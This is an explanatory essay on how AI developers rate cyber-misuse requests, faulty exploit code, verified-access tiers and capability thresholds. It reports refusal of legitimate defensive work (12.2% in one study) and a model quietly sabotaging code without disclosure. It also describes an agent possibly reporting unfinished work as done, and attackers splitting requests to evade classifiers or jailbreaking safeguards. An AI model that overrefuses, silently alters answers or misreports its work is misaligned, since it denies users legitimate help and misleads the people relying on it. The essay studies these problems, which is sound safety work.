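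Technical Complexity is the parameter most relevant to faulty code. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* defines it as the expertise that the response demonstrates "if executed correctly", and the full paper also assumes that the model complies fully and correctly. An expert therefore rates the answer that a perfect model would give, and the rating stays the same even if the real model would write an exploit that crashes.

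Linder and colleagues made this choice so that companies could decide in advance how to treat requests that are still too hard for any model, without rewriting the policy each time models improve. Offensive Action Contribution and Defensive Benefit also assume that the model does what the user asked, so inaccuracy doesn't lower those ratings.

Assuming that a model's code works makes a weak model look both more dangerous and more useful than it is. If four out of five of its exploits fail, refusing to write them prevents less harm than the ratings suggest, and also deprives defenders of less help. These two errors may not fully cancel, because attackers and defenders may differ in how well they can fix faulty exploits.

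A company would need to know something about the user to account for that difference. Linder and colleagues suggest a possible extension called "Technical Complexity Uplift", the gap between what the user can already do and the expertise the answer supplies. This is close to uplift as defined earlier. They acknowledge that a company often can't estimate this gap from a single request, since the request may contain no sign of the user's skill.

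The ratings also involve a good deal of judgement. Linder and colleagues' experts disagreed about whether extracting data from a Windows account database takes one to three years of security experience or three to ten.

### One request with three possible answers

The ex-employee from the laboratory section asked for a program that secretly copies documents from a company's computers to a machine at home. Experts might rate this request as a meaningful contribution to an attack, with medium risk, apprentice-level complexity, negligible defensive benefit and few legitimate users. Given those ratings, a model following Irregular's strictest sample policy would refuse the request. The ratings describe the request, so they would be the same whether the model wrote a working program, a faulty one or an outline in words.

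Suppose instead that a company used the parameters to rate the answers.

| Parameter | Working code | Faulty code | Outline in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive Action Contribution | Meaningful | Minimal or meaningful, depending on the repair | Minimal |
| Offensive Risk, if the attack succeeds | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Technical Complexity | Apprentice | Apprentice, once repaired | Non-expert or apprentice |
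| Defensive Benefit | Negligible | Negligible | Possibly moderate, for someone who wants to detect such programs |
| Expected Frequency for Legitimate Users | Quite uncommon | Quite uncommon | More common, if the user asked only for an explanation |

The faulty code's contribution is the only factor that is hard to rate. The program looked in the wrong folder and relied on an online service that doesn't exist. Someone who knows the company's computers could correct the folder in a minute, but would still need another way to send the documents, which was half of the program's purpose. The code might help a beginner very little.

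Linder and colleagues tell raters to judge an answer by the most it could contribute to any reasonable attack. A cautious rater would therefore assume that the user can repair the faulty program, and would rate it the same as the working one. The outline would still get a lower rating, because it leaves the main technical work to the user. Under this approach, the rating depends mainly on whether the answer provides code or only a description, and whether the code works hardly matters.

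That line makes sense for skilled attackers, who can repair code faster than they can write it from an outline. It is less clearly right for novices, who might get just as far with a good description, which wouldn't give them wrong file locations.

### Anthropic's rules for malware and debugging

In describing the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories. Separate AI systems called classifiers monitor the conversation. They are meant to block all "prohibited" requests and, for now, all "high-risk dual use" requests. They allow many "low-risk dual use" requests and are not meant to block "benign" ones.

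The prohibited category covers writing, improving, modifying or debugging malware. The benign category includes high-level descriptions of attacks, questions about past weaknesses, and questions about security practices that schools and textbooks cover. Developing an exploit counts as high-risk dual use. The rules therefore separate explanation from usable code much as the table above does, and they contain no exception for code that doesn't work.

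The ban on debugging matters most to someone with a faulty draft. It treats repairing malware as seriously as writing it, which fits the evidence that a draft can become dangerous once fixed. But ordinary debugging is on the benign list, so the classifier has to recognise that the code is malware. That may be hard if the user pastes in ten lines and an error message, because a function that copies files looks much the same in the ex-employee's program as in the backup script.

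Linder and colleagues use the term "request segmentation" for splitting an attack into innocent-looking requests. They cite GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, as a case where requests that each seemed to contribute little could add up to decisive parts of an attack. Their own framework can also miss such attacks because it rates one request at a time, so they recommend combining it with checks across a user's whole history. Repairing a faulty program tends to produce segmented requests, because each error message leads to another small question.

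Anthropic compensates for some of this uncertainty with what it calls a safety margin. The classifiers only let a request through if it looks clearly safe, so they block a large share of low-risk requests and some benign ones. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

### Where accuracy does count

Under Anthropic's rules, accuracy matters once a safeguard has failed. The same document proposes a scale for scoring jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. The score depends partly on "capability gain", or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. It falls if only some of the outputs work and the attacker needs expertise to tell which, because the model was supposed to replace that expertise.

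This explains fairly precisely why faulty code is worth less than working code, but there is an exception. Anthropic can raise the final severity if a single output is dangerous enough, such as a serious, previously unknown weakness in widely used software, even when the technique that produced it is unreliable. One correct answer among many wrong ones can be enough if an expert is reading them.

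Capability gain also depends on what other tools can already do. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that leads a model to discover Log4Shell, a weakness in widely used software, would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find it. Today the same jailbreak would score zero, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

OpenAI also considers usefulness when it tests safeguards. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which an automated attacker adapts its prompts over several turns, and graders score each response by whether it could meaningfully help with the harmful request. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the attacker's attempts. For ordinary safety tests, the main measure is the safe completion rate, the share of cases in which OpenAI's policies permit the model's response and actions, so a wrong response can still pass.

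Accuracy also indirectly affects how everyday requests are treated, because companies apply stricter rules to more capable models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said that GPT-6 Astra would launch with more friction for users than the company ultimately wants, after tests showed a large increase in hacking ability over GPT-5.6 Sol. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes a request that Anthropic's coding agent blocked, with an error message suggesting an older Claude model for users who kept getting blocked. The companies thus roughly account for how often a model's code is likely to work, without trying to predict whether a particular answer will.

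### Different answers for verified professionals

A company can avoid some of the guesswork about intent by checking who the user is. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a demonstration exploit, with documentation, for a published weakness. By default, either the user gets a warning and no answer, or GPT-5.5 refuses to write the exploit and offers defensive help instead, such as a scanner for affected versions or a document on how to fix the problem. For a verified defender, the same model writes the exploit and a vulnerable test server to run it against.

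The user then asks to try the exploit on a live website. GPT-5.5 offers the verified defender a safer check, while GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version for specialists, builds the attack. OpenAI chose these examples, so they show how it intends the models to behave but not how reliably they do so.

By autumn 2026, both companies had several levels of access.

| Access | Examples of permitted work | Examples of restricted work |
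|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra by default | Secure code review, patching | Demonstration exploits |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue with GPT-5.6 Sol | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Testing attacks on systems in live use |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red with GPT-5.6-Cyber | Exploit development, authorised security testing | Anything outside the approved use |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 by default | Secure coding, taking malware apart to study it | Writing or debugging malware, developing exploits |
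| Anthropic, Defense Access | Malware analysis, confirming reported weaknesses | Penetration testing, offensive tools |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Penetration testing, exploit development | Attacks on critical infrastructure, even as a test |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorised tests of power grids or payment systems | Mass destruction of data, extortion |

Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported the limits on the default version of Astra. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, sets out the entry requirements for the company's three verified tiers. An independent researcher can get Defense Access by proving their identity, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Only organisations can apply for Red Team Access, which covers up to 75 people, and they need evidence such as professional accreditation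 or a record of past tests. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

Stated intent still matters even with verification. Anthropic bans any request with a stated malicious purpose in every tier, whereas Irregular's experts ignored such statements when rating requests. Both positions are reasonable, since announcing a crime is good evidence about a person, but claiming to be a defender is very weak evidence.

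Google can act against a user later, as it did when it closed the account of the North Korean hackers who had asked Gemini for code. A company can do this after seeing a series of requests, whether or not the code worked.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measured how often the company's models complied with requests for advanced attack techniques at different access levels. GPT-5.6 Sol complied 1.5 per cent of the time with its standard safeguards and 2.0 per cent with Daybreak Blue, compared with 57.3 per cent for GPT-5.5-Cyber and 95.0 per cent for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

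Daybreak Blue removes the outside filters on GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model's response rate rises only from 1.5 to 2.0 per cent, so its own training accounts for nearly all of these refusals. Blue probably makes more difference to less extreme work such as malware analysis. The test measures how often a model responds, so a faulty exploit could count as a completed request, as in the laboratory tests of compliance.

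### Answers altered on purpose

A company could also train its model to accept a malicious request and return code with the harmful part removed or disabled. GPT-5 may have done something like this when Netskope asked for a script that would hide inside a Windows process and shut down security software. It wrote a "safer" script that did not do what Netskope wanted. Netskope considered this a new obstacle for attackers, because malware that relies on a model for a series of steps would fail if the model kept changing them.

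There is a reasonable case for partly correct answers, which withhold the part that does the damage and may waste hours of an attacker's time. After an open refusal, an attacker knows at once to rephrase the request or use another model, but a quiet substitution may go unnoticed. Substitution would work best against programs like PROMPTSTEAL, which run a model's commands without checking them.

How much protection deliberately faulty code gives depends on which part the model alters. If the model disables one line and leaves the rest, the user still gets the order of steps, the names of the tools and most of the code. Researchers who deliberately published broken exploits in the 1990s relied on the same idea, and a skilled person could undo the sabotage. An agent that tests its code would notice that the intended effect was missing and look for the reason. The safest alteration would remove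 most of what the user asked for, but the answer would then have few advantages over an open refusal.

Altered answers can also harm honest users. Suppose a defender asks for a program to test whether the company's security software detects a certain attack. If the model disables the attack without saying so, the security software raises no alert, and the defender can't tell whether it failed or had nothing to detect. If the defender expected the attack to do damage and it did none, they might wrongly conclude that the system was safe. A refusal would have been annoying, but it wouldn't have misled the defender.

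Many of the people who receive sabotaged code could be honest. In an invented example, 950 of 1,000 suspicious-looking requests come from honest users and 50 from attackers. If the model alters its answers to 12 per cent of the honest requests and 90 per cent of the malicious ones, 114 honest users and 45 attackers get sabotaged code, so more than 70 per cent of the altered answers go to honest users. Users who knew this could happen would have reason to suspect sabotage behind any ordinary bug.

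A script that leaves something out is a safe completion if the model clearly tells the user what is missing, and a deception if it does not. An honest user who is told can act on that information. Netskope does not report whether GPT-5 explained the change, so its example could be either.

In most of OpenAI's published examples, the refusal is explicit. GPT-5.5 says it won't write the exploit, then offers the scanner. GPT-5.6 Sol, asked for a tool to get past a Mac's password protection, replies plainly that it can't provide the code. The reply to the verified defender who wanted to attack a live website is less direct. It offers "the defensive version" and a plan without an exploit, but the user has to infer that the model has turned down the original task. That may be clear enough in a chat, but an agent passing the result to another program could easily lose the fact that the original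 task was refused.

When a model openly gives only part of the help requested, the general explanation it still provides may be what a novice most needs, as the onboarding uplift in RAND's trial suggests. Much of that information is available through an ordinary search, so the uplift from repeating it should usually be small. But a model can also tailor the explanation to the person's situation, which a textbook can't do. Rules that allow descriptions and block code therefore protect against the later stages of an attack better than the early ones.

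### Refusals that reach defenders

Stricter rules would close some of these gaps, but they would also hinder people doing legitimate work. Half of RAND's AI-assisted participants met refusals during authorised exercises. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of how often models refuse legitimate security requests. It analysed 2,390 single requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. The models refused 12.2 per cent of them overall. The rate was 19.5 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2 per cent for GPT-4o and 6.6 per cent for Llama 3.3.

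| Type of defensive work | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Assessing weaknesses | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Reading activity logs | 0% |

The refusals were most common where defensive work looks most like an attack. The AI models refused 30.5 per cent of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 per cent of other requests. But a statistical model that used only such words and claims of authorisation predicted refusals little better than chance, while one that used a numerical summary of the whole request's meaning predicted them well. Campbell and colleagues conclude that the AI models were reacting to a request's general resemblance to harmful ones.

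Saying that the work was authorised seemed to make the models more likely to refuse. They refused 21.8 per cent of requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6 per cent of those that didn't. People might mention authorisation mainly when a task looks suspicious, which could explain the gap. To check, the researchers removed the claims from the refused requests, and the refusal rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7 per cent. The claims themselves therefore seem to account for most of the difference. However, the overall rates imply that only about 130 requests mentioned authorisation, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

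These figures also need care because Campbell and colleagues counted general guidance without usable detail as a refusal, along with flat refusals and advice to consult a professional. A safe completion could therefore count as a refusal in their study. This makes sense for a student who needs a working command to stop an attack on their server, but the 12.2 per cent then includes some people who got partial help. All three models date from 2024, before OpenAI introduced safe completions, so the rates don't describe current models.

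Campbell and colleagues want models to reason about what users intend. Linder and colleagues doubt that models can do this reliably, because attackers can lie about their purpose. They found that three leading models refused a request to collect passwords and erase logs when it had one introduction, but complied with a request for the same actions when it had another. In both studies, a few words about purpose can change a model's decision even when the task stays the same. This is a good reason to verify people outside the chat, where a false claim is harder to make.

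Campbell and colleagues also argue that refusals don't affect attackers, since attackers can use models without safeguards. This is only partly true. The low-skilled attacker in the firewall campaign used commercial models, and the best open models are still some months behind the leading closed ones. Refusals can slow an attacker down or force them to use a weaker model, which then writes code with more faults.

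Agents make refusal decisions matter more for both attack and defense. Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) point out in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* that existing tests of hacking agents focus on how well the agents perform and neglect when they should refuse. A person whose request fails can rephrase it or do the job by hand, but Campbell and colleagues warn that a defensive agent may be unable to do either, and could leave a computer exposed while reporting that the work was finished.

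Newer models may refuse more accurately. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra is better than its predecessor at handling harmful requests safely and at avoiding needless refusals. But the tests behind this claim were not specific to cybersecurity, and they covered the model without its outside filters. Defenders who use the public version are also subject to those filters, which OpenAI warned would sometimes slow or stop legitimate security work.

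## How capability evaluations count partly correct help

A capability evaluation informs a decision about a whole model, whereas refusal rules deal with one answer at a time. The developer tests what the model can do, usually before release, and compares the results with a risk threshold it published in advance. If the model crosses the threshold, the developer is supposed to add stronger safeguards, such as tighter filters or better protection against model theft. At the highest risk levels, the developer may have to stop development.

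A model whose exploits usually fail could be harmless, or it could be one small improvement away from being dangerous. Whether evaluators can tell which depends on what the threshold covers and how they score code that almost works.

### Cyber thresholds in current frameworks

Most developers' cyber thresholds describe either a model that significantly helps people with little expertise or an AI system that carries out a whole attack without a person, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, counts specialised knowledge, troubleshooting guidance and procedural instruction as help if they meaningfully reduce the expertise, resources or time that a low-skilled attacker needs. A faulty draft with a sound plan could qualify, but companies have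 not agreed how large the reduction has to be.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes cyber among its critical capability levels, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no cyber threshold. The table gives Google DeepMind's wording as the Frontier Model Forum recorded it in January 2026. A zero-day exploit uses a weakness that the software's makers don't yet know about.

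| Threshold | What a model must do to cross it | What the wording emphasises |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finished attacks and their number |
| OpenAI, Critical | Develop working zero-day exploits for many well-defended critical systems without a person, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Finished attacks |
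| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | Give enough help with high-impact attacks to add to expected harm on a severe scale | Help, whatever the attacker's skill |
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold in this policy | – |

None of these thresholds refers directly to time saved by a person, although a model that made attackers much faster might remove one of OpenAI's bottlenecks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, uses time to measure the difficulty of tasks. A model reaches its sample cyber tier if it succeeds half the time on hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours, so it could fail half its attempts and still count as dangerous. METR doesn't present the template as its ideal framework, and notes that developers could base their tiers on uplift instead.

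OpenAI's High threshold for biology is meaningful help to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021. That fixed date avoids the shifting baseline that Paskov and colleagues warned about. The cyber threshold doesn't mention novices. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that AI could give human attackers a massive boost before it automates their work. The worry is reasonable, but the framework mentions automation as one way of removing bottlenecks and doesn't exclude others. In a later post, OpenAI described the High level more broadly, to include meaningful assistance with complex, stealthy intrusions.

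Some frameworks count help that falls well short of a finished attack. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, has three cyber tiers. The lowest includes models that give material technical assistance to attackers using known methods. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Microsoft's medium level covers a model that helps a low-skilled attacker plan certain attacks but not carry them out. Google DeepMind added lower "tracked" levels to its framework in April 2026, but only for weapons and for risks from AI research and misaligned models. A model that made small cyberattacks easier would not reach any formal level in that framework.

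Anthropic's policy covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research. One of its weapons thresholds concerns significant help to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Anthropic covers cyber offence in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework with its own capability tiers. The Forum's January list still had a cyber entry from an older version of the main policy. That entry covered models that could significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, and gave complex malware as an example.

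### When a developer cannot rule out a threshold

An exploit that almost works can affect a developer's decision even when the threshold requires working exploits, because developers don't always wait for proof that a model has crossed it. OpenAI treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what people might get from a model. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that they had.

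In August 2026, after several days of internal tests, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for its model Astra. The company paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High.

A model that repeatedly fails because of one small fault is harder to rule out as dangerous than one that writes nonsense. Google DeepMind formally allows for this by setting "alert thresholds" below its critical levels, to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

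A developer also has to consider what happens if someone gets past its model's safeguards. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) recommend that safety cases (arguments that a model is safe enough) not rely on the model's output becoming much worse when this happens.

### One model under four scores

An invented example shows how much the choice of score can matter. Evaluators set 20 harmless programming tasks, each with ten steps, and have one model draft code for each task. Three drafts work, and the other 17 each have seven correct steps. The evaluators then have skilled programmers and novices attempt the tasks with and without the drafts.

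| What the score counts | Result | Threshold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working code only | 3 of 20 drafts, or 15% | 50% | Below |
| Partial credit | 149 of 200 steps, or 74.5% | 60% | Above |
| Time saved by skilled programmers | 4 hours per task instead of 6, or 33% | 25% | Above |
| Rise in novices' success | 12% instead of 10%, or 2 points | 10 points | Below |

The model crosses two of the four thresholds, even though the drafts are identical in all four rows. A developer worried about finished attacks might look at the first row and release the model with its usual safeguards, but one worried about skilled attackers working faster would not.

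The result for working code also depends on how many attempts the evaluators allow. If every attempt at every task had an independent 15 per cent chance of working, five attempts would produce at least one working draft 56 per cent of the time, which would put the same model above the threshold.

Partial credit can make the model look more dangerous than it is, because the seven correct steps may be the easy ones. The Frontier Model Forum suggests testing whether a model does significantly better than other available resources on the tasks that hold attackers back, such as finding new weaknesses or developing complex malware. If the model fails at those tasks, 74.5 per cent is little cause for alarm. But if it gets them right and fails only at routine ones, most programmers could finish the job.

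The third row shows time saved by people who could do the work anyway. The Forum notes that frameworks generally leave out highly skilled attackers, even though these attackers may be able to do the most harm. The novices' gain of two percentage points is small, but it would mean 200 more successes among 10,000 novices. The Forum says it is still an open question how to treat small gains spread over many people.

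### A person alone, the model alone and the two together

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that a study of harmful uplift needs at least three conditions: a person with ordinary tools such as a search engine, the model by itself, and the two together. Comparing the person's results with and without the model isolates uplift, and comparing the combination with the model alone isolates what the person adds. To test whether the combination beats both of its parts, they define a synergy ratio:

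S = HAI / max(H, AI)

As in the uplift ratio U = HAI/H, HAI is the result for the person and model together, and H is the result for the person alone. AI is the result for the model alone. S is above 1 when the person and model did better together than either did alone. If the model's drafts are often faulty, a high S is a good sign that people are repairing them.

The next table continues the invented example and adds a group of intermediate programmers.

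| Skill | Person alone | Model alone | Together | U | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 10% | 15% | 12% | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Intermediate | 20% | 15% | 45% | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Skilled | 95% | 15% | 95% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The novices succeed slightly more often with the drafts than without them, but they would succeed more often still if they left the drafts unchanged, so they must be failing with some code that works. The intermediate programmers succeed three times as often as the model alone, so they are probably repairing many of the faulty drafts. Both ratios are 1 for the skilled programmers, who nearly always succeed anyway. The drafts save them two hours, which the researchers can detect only if they measure speed instead of success. That gives U = 6/4 = 1.5.

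Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold uplift as an example of the smallest effect that should cause concern. If performance is measured as a success rate, people who already succeed more than a fifth of the time can't improve fivefold, because the rate can't exceed 100 per cent. A threshold of U = 5 therefore works for novices, but the intermediate programmers could never reach it if their baseline were slightly higher.

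They also want each study to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the smallest effect of concern, because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. The number of people needed depends heavily on the baseline. Detecting a rise from 10 to 50 per cent would take roughly 30 people in each group, while detecting a rise from 2 to 10 per cent, which has the same U, would take about 220.

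The "model alone" condition is harder to define now that agents can test and repair their own code. In the table, it means one draft with no corrections. An agent might complete most of the same tasks, and a novice might then do best by not interfering. U would be very high for novices even though they had contributed almost nothing, and S would be at or below 1. For a threshold about help to novices, that would be as worrying as a skilled collaboration.

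### Isolating the effect of faulty code

These three conditions still can't isolate the effect of faulty code, because some of the drafts work. The four-group trial proposed earlier could, because each group would get something different: no code, a plan in words, faulty code or working code. Suppose researchers ran it with the same tasks and got these results, which are again invented.

| What people receive besides a search engine | Novices who succeed | Intermediate programmers who succeed |
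|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 20% |
| A plan in words | 14% | 30% |
| Faulty code | 4% | 37% |
| Working code | 60% | 90% |

These figures are consistent with the earlier totals. When 15 per cent of the drafts work, novices succeed 0.15 × 60 + 0.85 × 4 = 12 per cent of the time, and the same calculation for intermediate programmers gives 45 per cent. Compared with using a search engine alone, novices did six points worse when the code was faulty, but the few working drafts helped them enough to produce an overall gain of two points.

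For the intermediate programmers, faulty code adds 17 points, and a plan in words adds 10. More than half of the benefit could therefore come from the ideas, as people who worry about faulty code often argue. The novices do better with the plan than with the faulty code, so the code makes the ideas harder for them to use. Combining the two groups in a trial would hide this difference.

To make the comparison fair, researchers could start with programs that a model got wrong and have an expert repair each one with as few changes as possible, so that the two versions differ only in the fault. The plan should also come from the faulty version, including any mistaken ideas in it. If an expert wrote a better plan, the group given it would get help that the model never gave.

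Everyone who receives code should get the same warning that it may not work. If the researchers told only one group that its code was faulty, they would be doing part of the repair for that group. They would also need to analyse code errors separately from hallucinations.

The tasks have to be harmless stand-ins. The backup script would be a reasonable choice, because it has several steps, can fail without an error message and depends on the computer it runs on. But no stand-in can reproduce everything about an attack, such as a defender trying to stop it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking that results on a stand-in predict results on similar tasks before applying the results to less similar ones. Their example of an adequate prediction is one that explains more than a quarter of the variation in new data, which is a modest standard.

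A short debugging test before the trial would separate participants by skill better than job titles would. In IBM's translation experiment, even professional programmers differed greatly depending on how recently they had used Python. Researchers should also record participants' experience with AI, which appeared to matter a great deal in the William & Mary and IBM competition.

Testing two skill levels would double the size of the trial, from about 1,160 people to about 2,300. Raising the chance of detecting an effect from 80 per cent to the 95 per cent that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend would increase that to about 3,800. Each person could do several tasks under different conditions, which would reduce the number of people needed, but someone who has just wasted an hour on a faulty draft may distrust the next one.

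A fifth group should receive the faulty code together with an agent that can run and repair it. Without that group, the trial would only cover people repairing code by hand, which fewer attackers will need to do.

Running such a trial for every new model would be too slow. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past trials to work out how benchmark scores relate to uplift, then estimating a new model's uplift from its scores. But a relationship found in trials where people repaired code by hand would probably stop holding once agents repaired it for them.

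### Near misses in biology trials

Biology trials face a similar scoring problem, because few novices finish a long laboratory procedure with or without a model. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. After eight weeks, four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) had completed the core workflow. The difference was not statistically significant.

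A non-significant result in such a small sample is weak evidence of safety. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test, in which researchers choose a limit in advance and check whether the effect lies within it. In this trial, the 95 per cent interval ran from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. This is evidence against a fivefold uplift, but a doubling remains possible.

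Counting only finished workflows also ignores how far the other 144 people got. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 intermediate steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because many of the steps followed one another, so a group that was ahead at one would tend to stay ahead at the next. A statistical model that accounted for how far each person got gave a probability of 81 to 96 per cent that AI helped, depending on the task.

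In the task that depended most on exact details, the models also often suggested incorrect genetic sequences and materials. People with AI asked for their first materials sooner than people without it, but were about equally likely to ask for the right ones. At this stage, a score based on speed would have shown a benefit that a score based on accuracy would not. The faster start resembles the onboarding uplift in RAND's hacking trial.

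Experts can also grade written plans, without any laboratory work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes such a trial at Amazon, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Experts scored each part of a plan for accuracy and completeness on 11-point scales and estimated the plan's chance of success. Some plans written with a model scored as high as an expert's for the quality of their instructions. But even excellent instructions can add little to what people can find for themselves, and the trial confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons.

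A plan can get a high average score even if it contains a mistake that would make it fail. If seven parts score 9 and an essential part scores 0, the average is still 7.9. Graders could instead count critical errors, meaning mistakes that would stop the plan even if everything else were right. Gupta and colleagues did not do this, but they did ask experts to estimate the chance that the whole plan would succeed, and one critical error should sharply lower that estimate. Counting critical errors would also have the same weakness as the error counts in the SEED Labs study, where one error could be much harder to fix than several others.

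The Amazon trial separated help with writing a plan from help with revising one. Revision is the closest parallel to a person repairing a model's faulty draft, although in the trial the model helped revise a person's work. One group wrote plans without a model on the first day and revised them with one on the second. No group revised its plans without a model, so some of the improvement could have come from having another day to think.

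### Why near misses in code count for more

A mistake in a laboratory may take days to show, and correcting it can mean repeating all the work. Someone with faulty code can usually run it at once, read the error and try again with little effort. If each attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of success, someone who makes one attempt a week has a 34 per cent chance of succeeding within eight weeks, while someone who makes one every two minutes has a 79 per cent chance of succeeding within an hour.

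The same partial score should cause more concern for code than for a laboratory procedure, especially if an AI agent is making the attempts. The difference is smaller when a fault in the code produces no error message or appears only on a monitored system. Evaluators could account for this by reporting how many more attempts and how much more time the failed drafts needed before they worked.
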